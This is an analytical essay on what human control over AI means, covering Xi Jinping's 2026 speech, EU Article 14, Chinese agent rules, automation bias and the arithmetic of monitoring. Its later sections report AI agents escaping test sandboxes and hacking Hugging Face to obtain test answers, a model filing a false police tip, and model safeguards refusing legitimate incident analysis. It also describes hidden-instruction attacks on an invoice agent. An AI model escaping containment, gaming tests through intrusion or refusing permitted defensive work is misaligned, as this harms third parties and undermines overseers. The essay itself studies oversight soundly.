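# Human control over AI, national security and openness in international governance

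## What does "AI always under human control" mean, and whose control is meant?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should be able to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Governments of very different kinds say they support this principle, but they disagree about what follows from it, especially about whether security justifies keeping AI from foreigners and whether a company may publish a powerful model for anyone to download.

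China's president, Xi Jinping, addressed human control, national security and openness together when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) argued that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then asked them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", and to oppose any country's placing its own security above that of others. Earlier in the speech, he had urged them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Xi did not say who should hold the control, and whether a government can achieve all these aims at once depends on the answer.

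Xi has since repeated his demand for human control. At the White House on 24 September he again spoke of AI "always under human control", while Donald Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control, this time without the complaint about national security.

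That complaint is clearly aimed at the United States. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls it a "not too subtle dig at the US". The United States uses export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. These are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain foreign places or persons. Whether a given measure overstretches national security is a separate question with its own legal tests.

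*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that "open source" in Xi's sentence refers today to open weights, though the term also has an older, broader meaning. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else uses the model through the developer's service.

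### Where the formula comes from

Very little of this was new. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that promised the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" and made "Open-Source and Open" one of its four basic principles, in the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project (*China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). But the plan is weak evidence of a long commitment to publishing model weights. Webster points out that its drafters finished just after Google researchers published the paper that led to large language models, and could not have known where it would lead. By "open" they meant sharing research and technology in general, including between military and civilian laboratories.

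The exact phrase about human control came later, and Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee under China's science ministry. In CSET's English version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), people may accept or reject an AI service, and may withdraw from an interaction or terminate the system's operation at any time. The committee named no penalties or means of enforcement.

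Two years later, Xi adopted the phrase himself. The October 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs already combines the main elements of the Shanghai speech. In it, China calls for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", opposes barriers that come from "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and tells research and development bodies to ensure AI always remains under human control.

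These texts differ on who holds the control. In 2021, users have the rights to refuse a system and to switch it off. In 2023, the duty falls on developers. In 2026, Xi's means of control are laws, monitoring and emergency response, which are largely the work of states. Probably nobody in Beijing planned this change as a doctrine, but because of it, readers can't tell from the phrase alone whose control China is asking for.

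### "Controllable", "safe" and "secure"

Mandarin generally uses one word, *ānquán* (安全), for both safety and security, and the same word appears in *guójiā ānquán*, "national security". The host and two guests on Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) treat the word as untranslatable. In the speech, Xi's official translators translated *ānquán kěkòng* as "secure and controllable" in one place and a single *ānquán* as "safety and security" in another.

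In English, the July passage seems to jump from AI safety to national-security policy. The two subjects are closer in Xi's Chinese, where *ānquán* means both safety and security. He asks countries to make AI *ānquán* and "at the same time" (the official English has the looser "in the meantime") to stop stretching the *ānquán* of the nation. His verb, *fànhuà*, means to generalise a concept beyond its proper scope. He objects to a country using its own security to justify measures that make others less secure. He cannot be objecting to security measures as such, because he has just asked for a whole apparatus of them. English speakers who accept restrictions for the sake of "safety" but distrust those for the sake of "security" are relying on a distinction that the Chinese vocabulary does not make.

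*Kěkòng* (可控), "controllable", has a longer and less consistent history. In the 2010s, by Sheehan's account, Chinese officials used it for a vague idea of sovereign or state control over the whole chain of AI technology. From the early 2020s they also wrote explicitly of humanity losing control of AI. Lately they have also applied the word to industrial control, where the worry is that an AI-run plant could go wrong. *Shīkòng* (失控), "loss of control", has some of the same range of meanings. Near the end of the speech, Xi said that the staggering speed of AI's progress obliged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Most of the argument over what he meant concerns those words.

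### What Xi may have meant

The boldest interpretation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI and has a stake in this reading. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI wrote that Xi had warned that AI could escape human control. Earlier Chinese statements give this interpretation some support. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

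In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She takes "loss of control" more literally, as AI systems misbehaving. To her knowledge, Xi had not used the phrase about AI specifically before, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about what safety researchers call alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

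Two days before the speech, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an essay under the pen name Wen Ping titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"). Wen (2026) warns that people could give up independent judgement and submit to an algorithm's output, while systems that the public can neither understand nor question distribute information, resources and opportunities. This could happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient. Arcesati also suggests that, if the essay reflects the leadership's thinking, "human control" is widening to include the preservation of human judgement and power, a possibility that Western readers tend to miss.

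Sheehan reads "always under human control" as the standard Chinese expression for humanity's control over AI at the largest scale. He is more cautious about the speech's closing words. He warns that "loss of control" does not always refer to control at that scale, and that China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", meaning what a system might say. He still finds the words a striking way to end a speech that was largely a pitch to developing countries and to business.

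Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the disasters that safety researchers fear are certainly among the things Xi wants to avoid, whatever else "control" covers. But he puts more emphasis on the tension between development and security. Chinese leaders habitually insist on both, knowing that they can conflict, and have not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, asks why the subject has moved up the agenda. In the DigiChina forum, she argues that Chinese officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant matter while China's models lagged. Now that these models are approaching the highest level of general capability, she argues, China must address fears that other countries share if it wants to claim world leadership. Lu leaves open whether this is strategy or opportunism, and notes that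 China so far places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

These readings are more compatible than they seem. The domestic-technology reading fits the July passage worst, since a preference for home-made technology would be hard to square with asking a foreign audience for openness. The runaway-AI reading fits the closing sentence well, because Xi ties the need for precautions to how fast the technology is advancing. This doesn't show that runaway AI is his main worry, and the one emergency-response document that Sheehan describes points towards controlling content.

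The line on open source is similarly unclear. Sheehan read it as a continuation of the status quo, and had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open release, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source yet, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

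### European oversight and the researchers' "loss of control"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "human oversight" of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. This means that people must be able to understand, correct, override or stop the system. The requirement applies to a particular system in use and the particular people overseeing it, much as the Chinese norms of 2021 applied to the individual user. Xi's phrase is about AI as a whole and humanity as a whole, which makes it much harder to check.

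Safety researchers focus on loss of control, which they define as a situation in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A company with human overseers can still lose control if the system acts faster than they can follow or hides what it is doing. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank has not lost control, because the model is doing what the criminal wants.

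### Developer, user and state

The criminal's case shows why "human" is too broad a word here. A model's developer, its user or a state can each control it without the others having control.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in the week of Xi's speech and promised to release it with open weights. If a bank in Nairobi downloads the model and runs it on its own machines to answer customers' letters, the bank has a great deal of control over it. It can switch the model off, retrain it, or keep the same version for ten years. It can also try to remove the safeguards, which are measures in the model or the service around it that make the model refuse or block harmful uses. Moonshot has almost no control, because it cannot see what the bank does with the model, repair a fault in the bank's copy or take the copy back. Webster observes that China's government certainly has the ability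 to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Using that power would not affect a copy the bank had already downloaded. Kenya's government can give the bank orders, provided that it knows what the bank is running.

Had Moonshot kept K3 closed, the bank would send its letters to Moonshot's service. Moonshot could watch for abuse, change the model overnight or cut the bank off. The bank could stop using K3, but could not keep using it against Moonshot's will. Beijing could also order Moonshot to drop every customer in Kenya. A government can use whatever control its developers keep, which is a large part of why open weights appeal to countries without leading AI companies of their own. A closed model's abilities can still leak through distillation, in which someone copies some of them by training another model on its outputs and then controls the copy.

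Suppose the bank turns K3 into an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, with little human input. The agent handles payments, but it starts to move money against its instructions and evades the staff who try to halt it. Researchers would call this loss of control. With open weights, neither Moonshot nor Beijing could help, whereas with a closed model Moonshot could cut the agent off from outside if it noticed in time. But an agent can also go wrong on the developer's own machines, and keeping the weights private would not stop it there.

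## What does human control of an AI system require in practice?

Most companies will face more ordinary problems of control than the extreme case of a payments agent that evades the staff trying to halt it. Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent opens emailed invoices, compares each with the order and the delivery note, fills in the supplier's bank details and releases the money. It handles 2,000 invoices a month. The director tells the auditors that the agent is under human control because the bookkeeper can switch it off.

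That may be true, but the switch alone doesn't make it true.

### What the bookkeeper needs

A specific person must have the job of overseeing the AI agent and the authority to overrule it. If a company gives the job to "the finance team", each member can assume that a colleague is watching. If a bookkeeper oversees the agent's payments but has to ask the director before stopping one, or has to justify every stop afterwards, the director really holds the authority.

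She also needs to know what the agent is doing. She can see from a list of payments that €1,800 went to the timber merchant, but not that the agent changed the merchant's account number last Tuesday because an email contained instructions to do so.

The overseer needs time and skill to judge what she sees. Checking 2,000 invoices a month at three minutes each would take her 100 hours, which is much of the labour the company hoped to save. She must also know the business well enough to find it odd when a merchant that has traded for thirty years moves to a foreign bank. Experiments are needed to find out whether overseers with time and skill do catch such errors.

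The off switch also has to work. Closing the agent's window does not cancel forty payments already in the bank's queue. Stopping the agent can also do harm if suppliers go unpaid for a week because nobody remembers how to make the payments by hand.

Limits on what the agent can access protect the company while nobody is watching. The company can have its bank restrict the agent's login to paying listed accounts, up to €2,000 at a time and €50,000 a day. If the bookkeeper reviews the payments every five working days, the agent can misdirect at most €250,000 between reviews. The list must include account numbers as well as names, or the timber merchant's €1,800 still goes to the thief. The limits must also be stored where the agent can't edit them.

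Faults in an AI agent will appear after it is sold. For example, the developer may learn that someone can hide instructions to the agent from human readers by writing them in white text on a white page. Someone must then be able to repair the agent or restore an earlier version, which is fairly easy if the developer runs it as a service and much harder if customers have downloaded the model.

When a thief does get the money, someone has to explain what happened and bear the loss. This could be the furniture maker, the firm that sold the agent or the developer of the underlying model. If none of them is accountable, none has much reason to pay for the bookkeeper's hours.

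### Approving, supervising and setting limits in advance

If a company uses an AI agent to make payments, its bookkeeper could approve each payment before the agent sends it, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". She could instead watch the agent make payments and step in if needed ("on the loop"). Or the company could decide in advance what the agent may do and let it work within those limits.

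Approving every payment takes up the time of the person responsible, and with about a hundred invoices a day she may start clicking without reading. Supervision takes less work, but she has only seconds to stop an instant bank transfer. Limits set in advance don't require her time or quick reactions, but they depend on how well whoever set them foresaw the risks. For example, a thief who learns of the €2,000 threshold will send invoices for €1,950 to stay below it.

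A sensible company would combine the three. It might require the bookkeeper's approval for any new supplier or changed account number, hold large payments for an hour so she can stop them, and let the rest go through. An auditor who is told there is "a human in the loop" therefore learns very little unless he also finds out which decisions reach her.

An agent takes too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so companies that use agents tend to set limits in advance. Many Chinese experts put great trust in such limits, according to *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation of a Chinese policy document with commentary by the newsletter Geopolitechs. They think American fears of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdowns. They are largely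 right about the invoice agent, since the bank's daily ceiling applies however clever the agent is. The argument is weaker where the barrier is software that a capable model can probe. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

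### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

EU lawmakers have turned several of these conditions into law for the systems they class as high-risk. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The provider may build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The people whom the deployer puts in charge must be able to:

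- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it "in a safe state".

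All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

This list would serve a bookkeeper overseeing a high-risk system quite well. She would get information and a working stop switch, and the "safe state" ought to cover the forty payments in the queue. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should help her decide "if, when and how to intervene". This wording favours an alert about the changed account number over a raw log, though recitals explain a law and create no duties. Her authority comes from Article 26, which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time she must have.

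Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less specific about limits on what a system can do. It requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and a spending cap would be one way to comply. Article 20 covers repair, requiring a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Other law determines who bears the €1,800 lost to the thief.

Much depends on the meaning of "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would find the furniture maker's stop button and mark the requirement as met. An experimenter might slip fifty forged invoices into the month's pile and count how many the bookkeeper caught.

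Article 14 of the Act is mostly about supervision, but its strictest rule requires human approval of each action based on remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person at a distance, for instance by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these state uses can deprive someone of their liberty.

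The invoice agent almost certainly falls outside these rules. The high-risk list covers critical uses in areas such as education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, and paying suppliers isn't on it. That might change if the company also used the agent to score sole traders' creditworthiness.

No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it days beforehand, partly because technical standards were missing. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect three days after its publication, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems for listed uses that are on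 the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives providers some reason to sell early and avoid substantial changes afterwards.

### China's frameworks and its rules for agents

Chinese officials have written more about agents in particular, but none of the texts below would yet bind the furniture maker if it opened a factory in Guangdong.

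The oldest is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users. Developers should be able to revert commercial versions to earlier ones. Service providers should be able to trace responsibility to any other model their product relies on, and should keep their systems within a preset scope. Users in key sectors, such as government departments, should keep AI under human authorisation and control, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

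These users should also record and analyse cases where people reject the AI's decisions. This is a clever idea, and Article 14 has nothing like it. If the bookkeeper hasn't rejected a payment in six months, either the agent is excellent or she has stopped checking, and the company has a reason to find out which. Under a less helpful passage, providers should support users' "responsibilities of supervision and control" in consent forms and service agreements. A vendor could take that as permission to transfer the duty of control to the furniture maker by contract, without giving the bookkeeper any new way to exercise it.

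TC260 revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Unlike a stop button, a circuit breaker trips automatically. A company's circuit breaker could freeze all payments when the day's total reached three times the usual amount, even if the bookkeeper was away. The committee also introduced five risk levels, based on a system's use, intelligence and scale, and arranged its safety advice by life cycle stage instead of by role, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The new arrangement suits engineers but may make it harder for readers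 to see who should do what.

Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 is not binding, but they expect China to turn it into binding standards fairly fast. TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

On 19 May 2026 the committee added its Ethics-Safety Guidelines, which it describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), a report for the state-run China Daily, quotes the guidelines' call for people to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and provide means of emergency intervention, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). The same official summary counts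 financial activities among the key scenarios, so agents that move money are more central to this text than to the European one. Its advice to users is limited to using applications rationally, obeying the law and protecting themselves.

The most specific text, the Implementation Opinions on agents, had come out eleven days earlier. In it, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone (in Geopolitechs' translation). The furniture maker could reserve the choice of suppliers to its staff, require authorisation for large payments and let the agent handle small ones. Under the Opinions, the agent must not exceed its authorisation, and the user keeps the right to know what it does and the final say over what it does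 on its own.

Once the agent has sent €1,800 by instant transfer, the bookkeeper can no longer stop the payment. Her final say must therefore mean a delay before the money leaves, a way to get it back, or only the power to change the limits for next time, and the regulators don't specify which. They also write as if "the user" were one person, which fits the phone assistants that an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China mentions first in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026). But in a company, the director who authorises the agent and the bookkeeper who watches it may be different people with different interests.

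The official also lists *xíngwéi shīkòng*, loss of control over behaviour, among the risks of agents, alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The official is discussing everyday software with too many permissions. Two months before Xi used *shīkòng* in Shanghai, China's internet regulator was using the word for something much closer to the invoice agent than to a superhuman machine.

The Opinions provide for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, and for self-assessment and industry self-regulation of everyday office software. An invoice agent is office software that handles money, so it could fall into either category. On legal force, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the document as high-level opinions, and the State Council of China calls it "implementation guidelines" in English. A Reuters report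 in The Straits Times goes further, saying that developers are required to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the translation, that passage calls for developing tools and sets no deadline or penalty.

In July the CAC launched a global initiative on agents, which is also non-binding, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. It proposes common ways to identify agents and connect them across borders. That would matter to the furniture maker once its suppliers used agents too, because a forged invoice from an unidentifiable agent can't be traced to anyone. The host's summary of the Shanghai conference, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), likewise calls for agents with defined decision-making authority, behavioural limits and "behavior tracing". But Samm Sacks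 of New America, a Washington think tank, still had basic questions about responsibility after the same conference. In DigiChina's *Forum* she asks whether agents should have legal status, including liability.

The table shows how far each text would secure the bookkeeper's conditions if everyone followed it.

| Condition | EU Article 14 | TC260 frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines, 2026 | Opinions on agents, 2026 |
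|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with authority | Partly; Article 26 supplies the authority | Humans keep the final decision, but which humans is open | Humans lead, but which humans is open | The user has the final say |
| Information | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, as a right to know |
| Time and skill | Skill in part, time no | Skill in part, time no | Open | Open |
| Means to stop | Yes | Yes, including automatic breakers | Yes, in general terms | Tools still to come |
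| Limits on reach | In general terms | Yes, a preset scope | Open | Yes, the user's authorisation |
| Withdrawal or repair | Left to Article 20 | Yes, a return to earlier versions | Correction, in general terms | Recalls in sensitive sectors |
| Someone answerable | Left to other law | A chain of responsibility, without penalties | Traceable records only | Traceable records only |
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 | Guidance | Guidance | Policy direction to officials and industry |

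No text gives the bookkeeper enough time, which is the condition that costs an employer most.

### "Meaningful" human control

Even a company that met every condition in the table could have a bookkeeper who approves whatever appears on her screen. She would be in the loop and have a working switch, but most people would hesitate to say that she controls the agent. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain why in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they meant their account to cover other machines too, including self-driving cars.

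Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. In this sense, a man is in control when he decides to hand over his wallet, but not when his arm jerks in a seizure. They apply the idea to a whole system of people, software and procedures, and arrive at two conditions for human control.

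One requirement for human control is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can test for it by asking what the system would have done if the reasons had been different. A furniture maker that uses an AI agent to pay invoices wants to pay only what it owes, so it has good reason to withhold payment if a load of timber arrives rotten. An agent that compares the invoice with the order but doesn't receive the warehouse's complaint will pay anyway. It fails to track the company's reasons even if its stop button works. An agent that follows instructions a thief has hidden in an invoice as white text does worse, because it tracks the thief's reasons instead of the company's.

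The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have, and the second is that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose the vendor's engineer knows exactly how the agent works but regards lost money as the customer's problem, while the bookkeeper knows she will be blamed but has no idea why the agent pays what it pays. Neither meets both requirements, so tracing fails even if the company's chart shows a responsible officer. The Chinese texts use "traceability" differently. Regulators there want verifiable records of what an agent did, perhaps on a blockchain, and such records could be complete without leading to anyone who understood the system.

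A stop button lets people end behaviour that they have noticed and dislike. Tracking concerns what the system does when nobody is intervening, which for an agent is nearly all the time. Meaningful control therefore depends on how well the system is designed, and having a person watch every step is neither necessary nor sufficient. This makes the account well suited to agents, and it is a good reason not to treat "in the loop" as the safest setting by definition.

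Tracking has weaknesses as a guide to regulation. No one can test every way in which the reasons might have been different, and a system that tracks them well in testing may not do so when it later processes an unusual invoice. People still need a stop button for when tracking fails.

A deeper difficulty is deciding whose reasons the agent should follow when they conflict. The furniture maker may want to pay small suppliers late to keep its cash, while the suppliers want their money on time. The government wants the agent to refuse any payment to a firm under sanctions, whatever the company thinks, and the agent's developer may have built in refusals of its own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the "relevant" reasons, but somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and the developer, the user and the state will often disagree.

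Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, argues that people must keep ultimate control and never delegate value judgements to AI, in an interview with the People's Daily translated by Pekingnology (2026). This rule is easy to apply to a prison sentence but harder to apply to paying invoices, because the order in which a company pays its creditors in a bad month can decide which of them survives.

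## How well does human oversight work when it is tried?

Even with enough time and authority, a bookkeeper may approve a forged invoice because the AI agent has marked it as genuine. This is automation bias, which Article 14 tells overseers to watch for in themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, automation bias also leads people to discount information that contradicts the machine. It can make the bookkeeper miss a problem the agent didn't flag, or act on wrong advice.

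Researchers observed automation bias before today's AI existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites flight experiments that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. Participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. By 2020, researchers had also seen dermatologists become less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

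### Experiments on reviewers

The International AI Safety Report describes a recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. The first finding matters for the design of approval screens. If a bookkeeper can approve a payment suggested by AI with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, she is more likely to let a mistake through.

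*Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of a system they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is hard. One reason is that experience teaches people to trust a system that is usually right. If an agent is right about 99 invoices in 100, a bookkeeper who stops checking will also be right about 99 in 100 and will save hours, but the company employs her to catch the one the agent gets wrong.

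Companies can make reviewers think harder, for example by having a bookkeeper record her own decision before she sees the AI agent's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance, but that people like it less than a screen that takes little effort to use.

Evidence from experts doing realistic work is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where workers earn more by hurrying, and had them judge things in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none were of this kind. A bookkeeper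 who knows her suppliers and answers for the money should therefore do better than a stranger paid by the task. But thirteen studies are not many, and experts who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Adding AI tended to help when the person was the better judge, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments predate current models, which are better than people at more tasks, so adding a person probably hurts more often now. However, the main purpose of oversight is to prevent serious errors rather than to raise average accuracy. A bookkeeper who wrongly rejects a few good invoices may still be worth having if she stops the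 one payment that would ruin the company.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, attacked human oversight more directly in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that prescribed it for government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Green wrote before agents were in wide use, about officials who receive a score or a recommendation, but his demand for evidence applies to agents too. A test with forged invoices is one way for an employer to provide that evidence.

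### The arithmetic of review

Most of these experiments gave a person one output at a time. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a company often has an automated monitor read them all and pass only the suspicious ones to a person.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Checking every action for two minutes would take 667 hours a day, or about 83 people working eight-hour days. The company instead uses a monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 409 alerts a day, covering 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Checking these alerts takes nearly 14 hours at two minutes each.

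The monitor has saved the company more than 80 salaries, which is a strong argument for it. But only one alert in 45 is real, so reviewers are likely to start dismissing alerts without checking them. One reviewer gets through 240 alerts in eight hours. If the alerts arrive in random order and she makes no mistakes, she will find about five of the harmful actions.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If it flagged only 0.2% of harmless actions and 60% of harmful ones, the reviewer would have about 46 alerts and an hour and a half of work, but four harmful actions a day would pass unflagged instead of one. The company must also decide whether to hold flagged actions until the reviewer has checked them. If it lets them go ahead, the reviewer will often read about harm that has already happened, and if it holds them, hundreds of harmless actions will be delayed too.

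*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One person spending two minutes on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 153 years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude read them instead. That was probably the only practical choice, but it meant that the people in charge were relying on one Claude model to identify what others had done.

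### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests how well its models can break into computer systems. It runs the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off, so that the results show the models' full ability. In July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

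In a later technical report, OpenAI describes what its staff knew and did:

- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, a second alert led them to take a compromised internal service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and add restrictions.
- On 7 July they resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
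- On 19 July OpenAI received the alert that led it to the truth. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, people to investigate it and a way to stop the test, but those people misjudged how serious the alert was. Their judgement may have looked reasonable, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce alarming activity. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of how the agents were working together, and admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

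Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, using language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it first sent the logs to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and running the model on their own machines kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

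In this case, a developer's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack, and the company succeeded by using a model it controlled itself. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites the episode as one reason the United States should not ban foreign open-weight models, although he also expects such models to be capable of similar attacks before long. Hugging Face is more cautious and says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers can fix part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that does this. An unvetted victim would still have to wait for a developer's permission during an attack.

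### The false police tip

A smaller failure is closer to what might happen at the furniture maker. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

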